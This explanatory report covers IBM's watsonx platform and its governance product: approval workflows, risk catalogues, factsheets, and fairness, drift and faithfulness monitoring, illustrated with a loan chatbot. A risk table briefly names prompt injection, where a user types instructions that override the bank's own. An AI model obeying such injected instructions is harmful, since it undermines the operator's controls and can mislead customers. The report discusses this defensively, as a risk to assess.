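# IBM watsonx and watsonx.governance: the 2023 launch, how the governance software works and how IBM sells it

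## What IBM launched in 2023 and the older products behind it

IBM watsonx is a family of business software for building and overseeing AI systems. IBM announced it in May 2023 as a platform of three products. A company builds or adapts AI models in watsonx.ai, keeps the data for them in watsonx.data, and uses watsonx.governance to record, assess, approve, test and monitor the AI it runs. "Governance" here means a company's oversight of the AI it builds or buys, which is narrower than public regulation and separate from research on the safety of the most advanced models.

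watsonx.governance was the last of the three products to go on sale, but it had the longest history. IBM had sold the product's monitoring component since 2018 and owned its record-keeping component since 2010.

### Watson before watsonx

The name watsonx goes back to Watson, the question-answering system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* for IBM in 2011. IBM then put the Watson name on much of its commercial AI. In September 2018 it announced Watson tools for nine industries and professions, including a platform for farmers that used weather data, satellite images and tractor sensors (IBM, 2018). By April 2021 IBM reported more than 40,000 client engagements and was selling risk-management and financial planning software "with Watson" alongside its tools for data scientists (IBM, 2021), so buyers could no longer tell from the name what kind of product it was.

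The Watson brand suffered its most visible damage in health care. IBM built its Watson Health division partly by buying companies such as the health-data firm Truven in 2016. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project that missed its goals, and then ended the project. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell part of the division's assets to the private equity firm Francisco Partners for a reported $1 billion. The sale closed that June, and the new owner renamed the business Merative. On the day of the watsonx launch, Axios' *IBM's generative AI strike force* noted that IBM's revenue had fallen for ten straight years after Watson's quiz-show win. That figure covers the whole company, so Watson was not solely to blame, but it explains why reporters were somewhat wary of the new name.

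IBM kept selling Watson technology after selling off its Watson health business, increasingly as components for other companies' products. In October 2022, it was promoting "embeddable AI" to partners, who had built it into investment tools and help-desk software (IBM, 2022).

### What IBM promised in May and what it then sold

IBM presented watsonx on 9 May 2023 at Think, its annual conference, a little over five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. IBM focused its pitch on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. None of the three products was on sale yet. IBM (2023) described a platform "to be released", with the studio and the data store expected in July and the governance toolkit "later this year". IBM also listed planned models for code, for language and for satellite and climate data, but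 only selected clients were to get a first set, as a beta preview. The announcement ends with a notice that plans may change and that nobody should base a purchase on them.

On 11 July, as scheduled, Yusuf (2023) announced in *IBM watsonx is now available to help meet enterprises' AI for business* that watsonx.ai and watsonx.data were available, after trials with more than 150 users. The product covered less than IBM had described in May. Its models handled language tasks such as answering questions, summarising and sorting text, and Yusuf, then the IBM executive in charge of the software, listed uses beyond language among the aims for the following year. The customers he quoted mostly discussed possible uses. An auditor at the bank Citi, for example, spoke of "looking at the potential usage" of language models.

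IBM's own models in the studio could not generate text at first. According to IBM's *Generative AI that's tailored for your business needs with watsonx.ai*, the July release contained a family of "encoder-only" models called Slate, which turn text into numbers that software can use to classify it or extract facts from it. To generate text, customers could use the open models that IBM offered through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models shared by their developers. IBM's first generative models in the studio, the Granite series, went on general sale on 28 September.

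IBM (2023) extended its standard intellectual property protection to the watsonx models it had developed itself, including Granite, and published details of Granite's training data. Upgrade Magazine (2023) reported that the protection is an indemnity, meaning that IBM agrees by contract to cover customers against claims that a model infringes someone else's intellectual property. This was useful to cautious legal departments because nobody knew how courts would treat AI training data. But IBM made the promise for its own models, so customers who chose an open model from the same library could not assume they had the same cover.

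IBM (2023) announced on 14 November that watsonx.governance would be available in early December. ITPro's *IBM's watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* gave the date as 5 December.

| | Promised on 9 May 2023 | On sale by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| watsonx.ai | July | 11 July |
| watsonx.data | July | 11 July |
| watsonx.governance | "later this year" | 5 December |
| IBM's own models | Beta preview for selected clients | Slate in July, Granite from 28 September |

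IBM therefore kept to its timetable. Its language about explanation is harder to take literally. In the May release IBM offered documentation that would "drive transparent and explainable outcomes". In the same week its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Axios that anyone who calls a large AI model explainable "is not being completely truthful", since nobody can lay out its reasoning. He said a supplier can disclose the source data and let third parties measure whether the answers are biased. For large language models, "explainable" in IBM's material is best read as meaning this weaker combination of disclosure and outside testing.

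### From data to model to oversight

IBM designed watsonx.data as a "lakehouse", which combines a data warehouse with a data lake. A data warehouse holds orderly tables that analysts can query fast, but it is expensive. A data lake holds files of every kind in cheap storage, where they are harder to search. In a lakehouse, the data stays in cheap storage in open formats, and several query engines can work on it there. Users of watsonx.data can reach data on a customer's own machines and in different clouds through a single entry point, and the customer sets rules centrally on who may see what. IBM said watsonx.data could cut warehouse costs by up to 50 per cent. According to a footnote, IBM based that figure on a comparison of published 2023 list prices with those of several cloud vendors, rather than on savings measured by customers.

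Developers use the studio, watsonx.ai, to choose a model from a library, try out instructions on it, tune it on examples from their own business if instructions are not enough, and deploy it so that the company's other software can send it requests. They can also build older kinds of predictive model there, such as one that scores loan applications. Much of this existed before watsonx. According to IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*, a manual page for the company's bundle of data software, installing watsonx.ai installs two earlier IBM products, Watson Studio and Watson Machine Learning, with added support for generative AI. The library still included other developers' models in January 2026, when IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* listed versions of Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral alongside Granite.

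Suppose an insurer wants software to summarise claims letters. Its data team collects old letters in watsonx.data and removes anything the model should not be given. Developers in watsonx.ai pick a language model, write a prompt template (a reusable instruction with a gap for each new letter) and deploy it. Meanwhile, a manager opens a "use case" (a record of one business purpose for using AI) in watsonx.governance, and a developer links the template to it. The governance software gathers facts about the template as it moves from development into daily use, and tests the summaries against limits the insurer has set.

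A person has to make the link to the use case. According to IBM's OpenPages documentation, the software collects facts about models and templates "that you explicitly track". If the developers never register the template, this part of the system has nothing to record.

### Three older products in one package

The design of watsonx.governance draws a good deal on model risk management, a practice banks developed to control the harm models can do. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they might lose, so a bad model can cost them a lot of money. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with another regulator in 2011 and known to bankers as SR 11-7, described the danger as decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". Misuse matters as much as error because a sound model can do harm when it is used for a purpose it wasn't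 built for.

A bank keeps an inventory of its models and has each one validated, normally before its first use. Validation means examining the model's assumptions and data and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank continues to monitor the model afterwards because customers and markets change. The regulators also look for "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes as critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made. Software can hold the inventory and run many of the tests, but it can't give a validator the standing to stop a colleague's project.

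Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software is a database of a company's risks, the controls meant to contain them (such as a second signature on large payments), the rules the company must follow and the people responsible, with workflows that send forms from one approver to the next. IBM's GRC product is OpenPages, which began in 1996 as a publishing system for newspapers. Its makers turned to risk and compliance after a change of management in the early 2000s, and IBM bought the company in 2010. Dark Reading's *Acquisition expands IBM's business analytics capabilities to support compliance and risk management* reprints the announcement. MC Press Online's *IBM OpenPages GRC Platform V7.3* lists model risk as one of many modules, alongside others such as internal audit and financial controls. The model risk module was in use by 12 August 2020, when IBM (2020) offered customers a 19-screen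 tour of how it worked with IBM's monitoring software.

That monitoring software was Watson OpenScale. IBM announced it as AI OpenScale in October 2018, and AIwire (2018) reported its release on 14 December. It monitors models in use, checks their results for bias and is meant to explain individual decisions in business terms. From the start, IBM sold it as neutral between suppliers. IBM said in *New open and scalable platform makes it easy to use AI* (2018) that the software would work wherever a customer had built or was running its AI. Kerner (2018), in *IBM Opens Up Series of Security, AI and Cloud Initiatives*, listed Amazon's and Microsoft's machine-learning services among those it supported.

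IBM's research division proposed the idea for AI Factsheets, the documentation component, in 2018. A factsheet is a structured record of how a model was made, tested, approved and deployed. In December 2020, Dobrin (2020) announced that IBM would turn the idea into a product during 2021. On 23 January 2022, Sabhlok (2022) announced in *Introducing AI Factsheets on Cloud Pak for Data as a Service* that AI Factsheets was available on IBM's cloud as a feature of a data catalogue. It too could import records of models from Amazon's and Microsoft's services through OpenScale. IBM later made it a separate service.

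IBM's 2023 product, watsonx.governance, combines the capabilities of OpenScale and AI Factsheets with the model risk features of OpenPages "in a single service", according to the documentation for version 2.3.1. The combination was not new. In an undated brochure for banks working under SR 11-7, IBM already offered to test a model automatically, write the results into a factsheet and synchronise them with OpenPages. According to IBM's manual page, its earlier governance package for machine-learning models also included all three products, along with Watson Studio and a data catalogue.

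In 2023 IBM added support for generative AI. Customers could now register foundation models and prompts and evaluate them with measures made for language models, whether the models came from IBM, open-source developers or other suppliers. OpenScale had already handled other vendors' predictive models for five years, so IBM's claim to govern other vendors' AI was new only for generative AI. Customers could also now buy the pieces as one product.

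IBM chose to extend a banking method to language models, which American regulators have since avoided doing. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", though the Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own risk practices should guide how it controls them. The guidance therefore gives a bank no reason to run its chatbot through watsonx.governance, though the bank may have other good reasons. In IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management*, IBM's consultants predict that autonomous agents will eventually need a separate and probably stricter regime. They also sell advice on complying with the guidance, so their forecast calls for some caution.

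### The platform in late 2026

All three products still exist. The newest main version of watsonx.governance is 2.4, which IBM announced on 9 June 2026. Leblanc (2026), in *watsonx.governance 2.4*, gave planned release dates of 17 June for the version customers install themselves and a week later for the cloud versions. AI Factsheets is still available separately for machine-learning models, though IBM lists only fixes for it in the June 2026 notes to its software platform.

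The 2023 division has blurred, mainly because IBM has moved older products under the new names. IBM's *What's new* shows that by July 2026 Watson Studio had become watsonx.ai Studio, Watson Machine Learning had become watsonx.ai Runtime, and the data catalogue that first housed AI Factsheets had become watsonx.data intelligence. The emphasis has changed too. *IBM's enterprise AI operating model takes shape* (Gayton, 2026), which carries a disclosure note, sorts IBM's AI business under four headings: agent orchestration, trusted data, intelligent operations and governance. Data and governance remain from the original three, but the model-building studio, which led the 2023 launch, has no heading of its own.

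Agents and watsonx Orchestrate have taken that place. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools and other software. In May 2023 Orchestrate was a minor item in the announcement, a "digital labor" product due to receive a language model. By 27 October 2026, *IBM watsonx Orchestrate advances enterprise AI agent management with new capabilities* (Livingston, 2026) was presenting it as the place to manage all of a company's agents, including those built with Amazon, Microsoft or Google tools. Its new gateway finds such agents and the models and tools they use, and applies common controls to them. Its catalogue shows test results, risk signals and compliance information for selected agents.

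Much of that is governance under a different name. IBM also advertises watsonx.governance as a way to "govern any AI, anywhere". A company that wants to register, test and control its agents can now do so in two IBM products, and will have to decide which one holds the record its auditors rely on.

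## How an AI project is registered, risk-assessed and approved

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about loans. A language model will write the answers, using passages the software looks up in the bank's product documents. Before anyone builds the chatbot, someone registers it in the governance console, the part of watsonx.governance based on OpenPages.

*Simplify Your AI Journey*, an IBM handbook (Rangarao, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), describes the default route for such a project. A real bank's process may differ, because customers can change the stages and IBM has since released newer versions of the software.

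### From proposal to "approved for development"

Any member of the business can propose a use case. In this example, the manager of the loans department proposes it and becomes its owner. Before anything else can start, she has to create a record with a name, an owner, a description and a "business entity", which is the part of the bank the project belongs to. She may also state the use case's purpose and mark it as AI or non-AI.

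In the next stage, data gathering, the owner or a risk assessor enters an initial estimate of the risk level, names a technical owner and states whether the project will use a foundation model. They also name the stakeholders who will give final approval. The project stays at this stage until the required fields are filled in.

Letting the owner name the stakeholders is a weakness, because she can choose her own reviewers. A bank can prevent this by fixing the list in a template, so that every customer-facing chatbot goes to the legal and compliance teams.

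IBM calls the third stage "initial approval". The owner must answer a questionnaire about the project. The software assigns risks based on her answers, and she decides whether each one is relevant. The project can't move on until someone has decided on every assigned risk. The owner can also fill in a questionnaire on whether the EU AI Act applies, but the default workflow doesn't require it.

Rangarao and colleagues also describe a fuller process in which a subject-matter expert checks the list of risks, links the project to the laws, internal policies and business processes those risks affect, and can set up controls. For example, a compliance specialist might require the loan chatbot to pass any question about missed payments to a human. The default workflow has no separate stage for this expert, so the bank would have to add one or name the expert as a stakeholder.

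The console then notifies the stakeholders, who each approve or reject the project and comment on their decision. Once all of them have approved it, the status changes to "approved for development" and the console notifies the owner and the technical owner. A single reviewer, such as a lawyer, can therefore block a project that everyone else supports, and a reviewer who doesn't respond also holds it up.

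### How answers become risks

The software assigns risks by applying fixed rules to the owner's answers. For example, a rule might add the risk of "non-disclosure" whenever the owner says that customers will deal with the AI directly. The same answers always produce the same list of risks, and an auditor can trace each risk back to the answer that triggered it.

The drawback is that the rules depend entirely on what the owner reports. If she says the chatbot gives information and never advice, a rule about advice won't trigger, even if customers treat what they read as advice. In the default workflow, she also assesses the risks identified from her answers. But according to IBM's *watsonx.governance Model Risk Governance (MRG) workflows*, a questionnaire goes through its own review and approval stages, which a bank can assign to someone outside the project. Staff can also attach risks by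 hand, according to IBM's *Solution components in Governance console*, and the stakeholders see the use case before they approve it. These safeguards all depend on a reviewer who knows enough about the project to notice a wrong answer.

The risks come from the AI Risk Atlas, which grew out of a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board. The paper *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks into four categories by where they arise: in the data that goes into a model, in the model's use (called inference), in its output, or outside the technology. Within each category, it groups risks by "dimensions" such as fairness, accuracy and explainability. Each entry describes a risk, explains why it matters, gives a public example if there is one, and links to similar entries in other catalogues. Several entries apply to the loan chatbot.

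| Atlas entry | Category | How it could arise in the loan chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information in data | Input | Developers tune the model on old customer letters that contain names and account details |
| Prompt injection attack | Inference | A user types instructions that override the bank's own |
| Incomplete advice | Output | The chatbot recommends a larger loan without knowing the customer's income |
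| Non-disclosure | Output | Customers think they are writing to an employee |
| Incomplete usage definition | Non-technical | Nobody has written down whether the chatbot may discuss a customer's own application |
| Unrepresentative risk testing | Non-technical | Testers ask tidy questions, while customers write in fragments |

In the entry "Incomplete usage definition", Bagehorn and colleagues warn that nobody can properly work out a model's risks without knowing how, where and for what it will be used. Yet the purpose field on IBM's own form is optional. The compulsory description may include this information if the owner writes a good one.

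Once the bank has accepted a risk, the risk's owner estimates how serious and how likely it is and records a plan for reducing it. The Atlas supplies only the starting list, and a bank can add its own risks or use another catalogue as well.

IBM's researchers have also built Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools around the Atlas. Its core is a knowledge graph, a database that records how items are related. The graph links risks in the Atlas to their counterparts in other catalogues, such as those of the US standards agency NIST and the security group OWASP. It also links risks to possible remedies, including actions recommended in NIST's guidance and "detectors", models that run alongside an AI system and flag problems such as biased text.

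Nexus can also use a language model to pick out the relevant risks from a description of the project and to help staff answer compliance questionnaires. The model could catch a risk that no fixed rule covers. But it may give different answers to the same description, and Bagehorn and colleagues report no test of how often theirs picks the right risks. They expect people to remain essential for compliance and audit. A bank would be wise to treat the model's list as suggestions, especially if the person checking it wants the project approved.

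The most useful outside assessment comes from the audit firm Eticas. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, July 2026) called the Atlas and its tools "among the most operationally serious of the published frameworks". It also credited IBM with including a category for AI agents, which was not among the four categories that Bagehorn and colleagues described in March 2025.

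Eticas had two criticisms. The first is that IBM sorts risks by stage of development, which suits developers but makes the risks harder to match to laws, since regulators think in terms of kinds of harm. The second is that IBM emphasises automated detection and gives too little weight to organisational controls and human judgment, where Eticas says many of the failures it has seen begin. The second criticism applies more to Nexus than to watsonx.governance, where people make the decisions at each stage of approval. Eticas sells audits and has its own competing catalogue, but it also collaborates with IBM, which has included that catalogue in Nexus.

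In the same paper, Galdon Clavell and colleagues also criticize most risk catalogues more broadly for naming risks without showing how to measure them. They graded one risk that matches an Atlas entry exactly, a model revealing personal information, using published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the testers gave it no example of doing so, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. A reviewer who marks this risk as "relevant" to the loan chatbot hasn't measured how often the chatbot would reveal personal information, so the bank has to test for that.

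### Approving the model itself

The bank approves the language model separately from the chatbot. One model may serve many projects, so it makes sense to check its licence once rather than for each project. IBM's default workflow for approving a model has stages for legal, AI ethics and finance.

The lawyers check the licence, where the training data came from, whether the supplier will train future models on the bank's data, and what legal protection the supplier offers. Rangarao and colleagues mention that a supplier's indemnity might exclude customer-facing uses, which would be a serious problem for this chatbot.

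Ethics reviewers consider fairness, privacy, transparency, explainability and how well the model handles unusual or hostile inputs. They can use outside ratings such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores models on 100 indicators of openness. Finance staff consider the price of the licence, the cost of each answer, the cost of leaving the supplier later and whether it would be better for the bank to buy a finished chatbot.

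These reviewers may want different things, for example when a model performs better than the alternatives but the origin of its training data is doubtful. Rangarao and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance who makes such trade-offs and how to record them.

An approved model may still be unsafe for some purposes. Rangarao and colleagues point out that a model may show no unfairness when examined on its own, because unfairness can depend on how the bank uses the output. IBM therefore provides three risk questionnaires, covering the model, the use case and the two together. The third questionnaire is probably the most valuable for the loan chatbot, because vague answers about repayment terms could cost a customer money, though similar vagueness about cooking may be harmless.

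The bank also gives each model a risk tier. Someone fills in a scorecard, and the software calculates a score and a tier from the answers, using settings stored in the console. The number of business areas that rely on the model can also affect the tier. Under IBM's standard access rights, developers and validators can't change the settings, though a developer could still lower a model's tier by giving more favorable answers. Two banks with different settings could put the same model in different tiers, so a tier means little outside the bank that assigned it.

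### Validation and deployment

After the project is approved, developers write the prompt template and connect it to the loan documents. Someone then assigns a validator to test the result. Rangarao and colleagues describe the validator as an independent data scientist or engineer who works with data similar to what the chatbot will process in use. After validation, the deployment approval workflow starts, and an AI committee must approve the chatbot before it goes live.

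The standard access rights support this separation of duties. Developers can't edit the record of a review, and validators can't delete any records. Staff can also file a formal "challenge" against a model, a deployment or a review, and the console stores the response. This helps with the "effective challenge" that bank regulators look for.

In the handbook's instructions, a developer moves the prompt template into production by choosing an option from a menu, and a programmer can change a model's recorded stage with one line of code. The instructions don't mention any check that the committee has approved. A bank that wants the committee's decision to be binding should restrict who can take these steps or build the check into its own release process.

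### What goes into a factsheet

Each model or prompt template attached to a use case has its own factsheet. The software fills in much of it, including technical details of the model, measurements from training and the results of later tests. People have to enter the intended use, the reasons for choosing the model and the situations in which it should not be used.

The factsheet also shows the template's lifecycle stage. The template enters "development" when a developer links it to the use case, "validation" when someone runs an evaluation and "operation" when someone moves it into production. These labels show which steps people have taken but give little indication of the results. The handbook suggests at least ten test examples for an evaluation, but a template reaches "validation" even if it fails them all.

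Automatic capture works best when the bank builds the chatbot in watsonx.ai. If the model runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's service, a developer first writes code that registers the prompt, the model and its supplier. Rangarao and colleagues report that an unnamed British bank used this method in a pilot for its own chatbot. The bank may have even less access to a chatbot it buys ready-made. The handbook advises asking the supplier whether live monitoring is possible and, if it isn't, whether a periodic report would be enough.

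After a model launches, staff file a change request when they want to alter it or when its data or the business around it changes, and reviewers decide whether the change is "material". Administrators can ask the model's owner every year or quarter to confirm that its record is still complete and accurate. A final workflow takes the model out of production and retires it.

Before IBM turned factsheets into a product, its researchers studied how hard such records are to write. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues interviewed six data scientists, half of them from outside their organisation. They then gave nine IBM developers a sample factsheet with 39 questions and asked them to document their own models. Six of the nine returned for a second session with only ten questions and still found the task difficult and slow.

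Some developers had forgotten important details. In one case it took several hours over two days to work out how a data scientist had transformed a small data set, even though the data scientist was available to answer questions. Most developers assumed that bias wasn't an issue for their model and called the question "not applicable", but the researchers' further questions showed that bias was possible. Developers also struggled to guess what readers would need to know. These cases show that competent people can fill in a form in good faith and still leave out important information, but the sample was small and came mostly from one company, so it can't show how common such problems are.

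Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, drew on factsheets for nearly two dozen models. They proposed seven steps:

1. Find out what the readers need.
2. Find out what the writers can supply.
3. Design a template.
4. Try filling it in.
5. Have the real writers complete it.
6. Test the result on the real readers.
7. Repeat the process for other audiences.

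They concluded that no single template fits every model. A start-up's factsheet might give only a purpose, inputs and outputs, while a company's in a regulated industry might run to a hundred pages or more. IBM's comparison with a nutrition label is therefore a little misleading, since nutrition labels are useful because they follow the same format on every packet.

IBM's product addresses some of the problems the researchers found. Automatic capture helps with details that developers forget, and a branching questionnaire can raise a risk that a developer would have dismissed. Hind and colleagues had similarly suggested a guided series of questions for anyone who marks bias as not applicable. Poor motivation is harder to fix with software. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of their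 use for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group. They found that staff often had too little time or incentive to write good records, and that the task fitted poorly into their daily work. A compulsory field can make the loan chatbot's developers write something, but they may write as little as possible.

### Unregistered AI and outdated records

If a branch manager sets up her own loan chatbot without registering it, the chatbot bypasses risk assessment and approval. People in the industry call unregistered AI like this "shadow AI". IBM connects watsonx.governance to another of its products, Guardium AI Security, which looks for unregistered AI deployments. The bank can keep them in the console's "Discovered AI" library until it brings them under the normal process.

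This is better than waiting for people to admit they skipped the process, but the bank learns only that a system is running. Someone still has to find its owner, learn its purpose and take it through the approvals it skipped, probably while customers are already using it. The bank also has to decide whether to switch the chatbot off in the meantime.

A registered system can also cause trouble if it changes and nobody updates its record. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give a hypothetical example much like the loan chatbot. Three weeks after a company assesses a chatbot that advises on credit, staff update the documents it draws on, and the share of answers containing invented information rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses the chatbot because the model hasn't changed. They list IBM's factsheets among the kinds of document that would still show the old figure, but accept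 that such documents are designed to inform people rather than to stop a deployment.

Paul and Nandy cite IBM's original research proposal, but watsonx.governance does more than that proposal describes. It can add new test results to the record and alert staff when a measurement crosses a limit. Its change requests also cover changes to a model's data. But someone has to set up the monitoring and recognise that replacing a few loan documents is a change worth reporting. With Paul and Nandy's software, staff would not have to make that judgement. It compares the current documents with those in place at the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ.

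## How deployed models are tested and monitored

Once a model is in use, watsonx.governance tests it on a schedule. The tests use payload data, which is the inputs the model receives and the outputs it returns, and feedback data, which is examples with known correct answers. The software calculates a metric from these records and compares it with a limit the customer has set. If the metric breaches the limit, an alert appears on a dashboard, and the software can also email staff. It keeps past results, so staff can see when a score began to fall.

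For models that answer requests as they arrive, IBM's *Evaluating AI models* gives a default schedule of once an hour for most tests and once a day for drift. When the software detects bias or a drop in accuracy, people have to fix it by labeling the problem records by hand, retraining the model and deploying the new version.

The most direct test is quality, which measures how often the model is right. It requires feedback data, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. Much of the monitoring therefore relies on payload data, which is available immediately but doesn't show whether the model was right.

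### Two fairness scores for the same model

IBM's main fairness metric is disparate impact, the rate of favourable outcomes in a monitored group divided by the rate in a reference group. The customer chooses the groups, the favourable outcome and the limit. IBM's *Fairness evaluations* gives the example of a credit model that rates 80% of the monitored group and 100% of the reference group as "no risk", which gives a disparate impact of 80%.

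Suppose a bank's model approves 140 of 200 men and 50 of 100 women. The rates are 70% and 50%, so the disparate impact is 0.50/0.70, or 71%. If the bank has set a limit of 80%, the model fails.

IBM also uses a method called perturbation. According to IBM's *Calculating fairness*, the software copies each woman's record, changes only "female" to "male" and sends the copy to the model. It does the reverse with the men's records. Suppose the model approves 52 of the women relabelled as men and 136 of the men relabelled as women.

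| Label the model sees | Original records approved | Relabelled copies approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 50 of 100 | 136 of 200 | 186 of 300 (62%) |
| Male | 140 of 200 | 52 of 100 | 192 of 300 (64%) |

The ratio is now 0.62/0.64, or 97%, and the model passes easily.

The two scores differ because both rows of the table describe the same 300 people. Differences between the men and the women in income, job or credit history cancel out, and only the effect of the label remains. Perturbation is therefore a good test of whether the model reacts to the word "female", but it misses bias that works through other features. If the model gives part-time workers lower scores, and more of the women work part-time, relabelling a woman as a man doesn't change her part-time job, so the model still refuses her.

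The 71% shows a gap that somebody should explain and that is not visible in the 97%. The gap doesn't prove that the model is unfair, since the women in this sample might be less able to repay.

IBM's *Reviewing evaluation results* lists four views on the dashboard, and the figure staff see depends on which one they open. "Payload" uses the actual requests and would give 71% here, while "Balanced" adds the perturbed records and would give 97%. The other two cover the training data and the output of IBM's bias correction. IBM doesn't say which view supplies the headline score. Its account of the calculation suggests that the perturbed records count when the software decides whether to report bias, so a bank should check the payload view even when there is no alert.

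Many lenders leave sex out of their models, so there is no label to switch when testing for bias. IBM offers a test for indirect bias in these cases. The bank names sex or age as an extra field, and the software looks for values in the model's inputs that correlate with it. IBM's example is the profession "student", which suggests a young applicant.

The software can also compare the groups' error rates, such as how often the model refuses good borrowers in each group. These metrics come closer to what most people mean by fairness, but they require knowing who would have repaid, and the bank doesn't know this for anyone it turned down. Staff should also check how they read negative scores, because IBM's guide gets this wrong. It defines "statistical parity difference" as the monitored group's rate minus the reference group's, which gives −20 percentage points for the women in the example.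 But it then says that a score below zero means "higher benefits for the monitored group", when it means lower benefits.

People usually make the repairs, but IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions* describes an exception called "active debiasing", which is off by default. If the bank's application requests a debiased answer and the software flags the model's treatment of an applicant as unfair, the software returns the model's answer for the relabelled record instead. This could help a woman whom the model refuses because of her sex, but not the part-time worker, whose answer is the same under either label.

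### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The software can estimate whether a bank's lending model has become less accurate without waiting years to see which loans are repaid. It trains a second model, called an error predictor, to recognize the kinds of record that the lending model got wrong in testing.

In an example from IBM's *Drift metrics*, a model is right about 90% of its test records. Once deployed, it receives 1,000 new records in three hours, and the error predictor finds that 200 of them resemble the model's past mistakes. The software counts the other 800 as correct, so it estimates accuracy at 80% and reports a drop of 10 percentage points.

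This works well when the mix of applicants changes. For example, if the model has always judged self-employed people poorly and more of them start to apply, the estimate should fall long before the first missed payment.

But the right answers can change while the inputs look the same. Suppose a town's largest employer is about to close. Its workers apply for loans with the same salaries and credit histories as last year, and the model approves them as before, but many will default. Because their applications look normal, the error predictor still estimates 90%. Data scientists call this concept drift, and the bank can confirm it only by collecting new feedback data.

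The error predictor may also fail to learn anything useful, perhaps because the monitored model made too few mistakes. In that case IBM's software turns the drift evaluation off, and the manual tells customers that "no action is required". A bank would be unwise to treat a lack of drift alerts as good news without checking that the evaluation is running.

IBM has since replaced this monitor with a similar one, "Drift v2". In October 2025, IBM's *What's new and changed in Watson OpenScale* announced that version 5.3 of its data software would drop the original drift evaluation, and told customers to switch. According to IBM's *Drift v2 evaluations*, the new version includes "model quality drift", which, like the original, trains an error predictor and works without correct answers. The predictor can now use the model's confidence in its answers as well as the inputs, but it has the same trouble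 with concept drift, since a model can be just as confident about the workers who are about to lose their jobs.

Drift v2 also measures changes in a model's inputs and outputs. For predictive models, it compares the spread of values in important inputs, such as income, with the spread in the training data. For language models, it can track the length of questions and answers, or convert text into numbers and count the records that look unlike the baseline. These tests detect a change, and staff then have to find out whether it matters.

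For language models, the software builds the baseline from payload records, which are the model's own earlier traffic. If a chatbot gave bad advice from the first day, the baseline would include that advice, and the chatbot could keep giving it without any drift.

### Scoring a chatbot's answers

The loan chatbot from the previous section writes free text, so most of the metrics above do not apply to it. IBM supports fairness and quality evaluations of a language model only when the model sorts text into categories. If the chatbot gave women less helpful answers than men, the disparate impact metric could not show it.

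The software scores other properties of the text instead. IBM's *Evaluation metrics* defines the main ones, and each has gaps.

| Metric | What it measures | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the retrieved documents support the answer | The documents are out of date |
| Answer relevance | Whether the answer addresses the question | The chatbot answers directly but gives the wrong interest rate |
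| Context relevance | Whether the retrieved passages suit the question | An important exception is on the next page |
| HAP | Hate, abuse and profanity in the input or output | The chatbot politely discourages a customer because of her age |
| PII | Personal information in the input or output | The chatbot reveals the bank's internal lending limits |

Faithfulness is the most important of these for a chatbot that answers from documents, but it is easily mistaken for truth. The score runs from 0 to 1, and IBM's *Faithfulness Metric*, a page of its programming manual, sets a default lower limit of 0.7. A good answer can fall below that limit. In sample results from IBM's *Agentic AI evaluation*, a test system's answer to "What is concept drift?" scores 0.92 for similarity to the correct answer but only 0.30 for faithfulness. The retrieved passages score 0.18 for relevance, so the system probably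 retrieved the wrong text and answered from what the model had learned in training.

A bad answer can also pass a faithfulness check. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system for screening breaches of environmental law, points out that a report citing a wrongly retrieved source can still count as faithful. If the loan chatbot retrieves last year's rates and quotes them exactly, its answer should get full marks for faithfulness even though it gives the customer the wrong rate.

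A faithfulness score also depends on the calculation method, and IBM's programming tools offer four. The default, "token_k_precision", appears from its name to measure how many of the answer's words occur in the retrieved text. The other three use a small model that compares sentences, a general language model as a judge, or Granite Guardian, IBM's model for detecting risky or unsupported text.

Measuring faithfulness by counting how many of the answer's words appear in the source document takes little computation, but it can miss errors in meaning. Suppose a bank's document says "borrowers may not repay early without a fee" and its chatbot says "borrowers may repay early without a fee". Every word of the answer is in the document, so the answer gets a perfect score even though it means the opposite. Two departments that both report a faithfulness of 0.9 may have measured different things,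 so the factsheet should record which method they used.

In December 2025, IBM added support for prompt templates that take a chat as input, but customers could evaluate them only in a production space and only on payload data. A bank that wanted to compare a chat template's answers with approved ones before launch would have to use another method, such as IBM's programming tools.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

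An "LLM judge" is a language model that grades another model's output. IBM's *Design-Time Evaluations* recommends small models for fast, cheap scoring and an LLM judge for "more nuanced analysis", but gives no error rates for either.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic detectors on more than 3,000 answers that people had labelled according to whether the supplied documents supported them. An LLM judge was right 74.9% of the time. It caught 82% of the unsupported answers, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. It did worse when the documents were longer than 5,000 characters, as a bank's loan terms easily could be.

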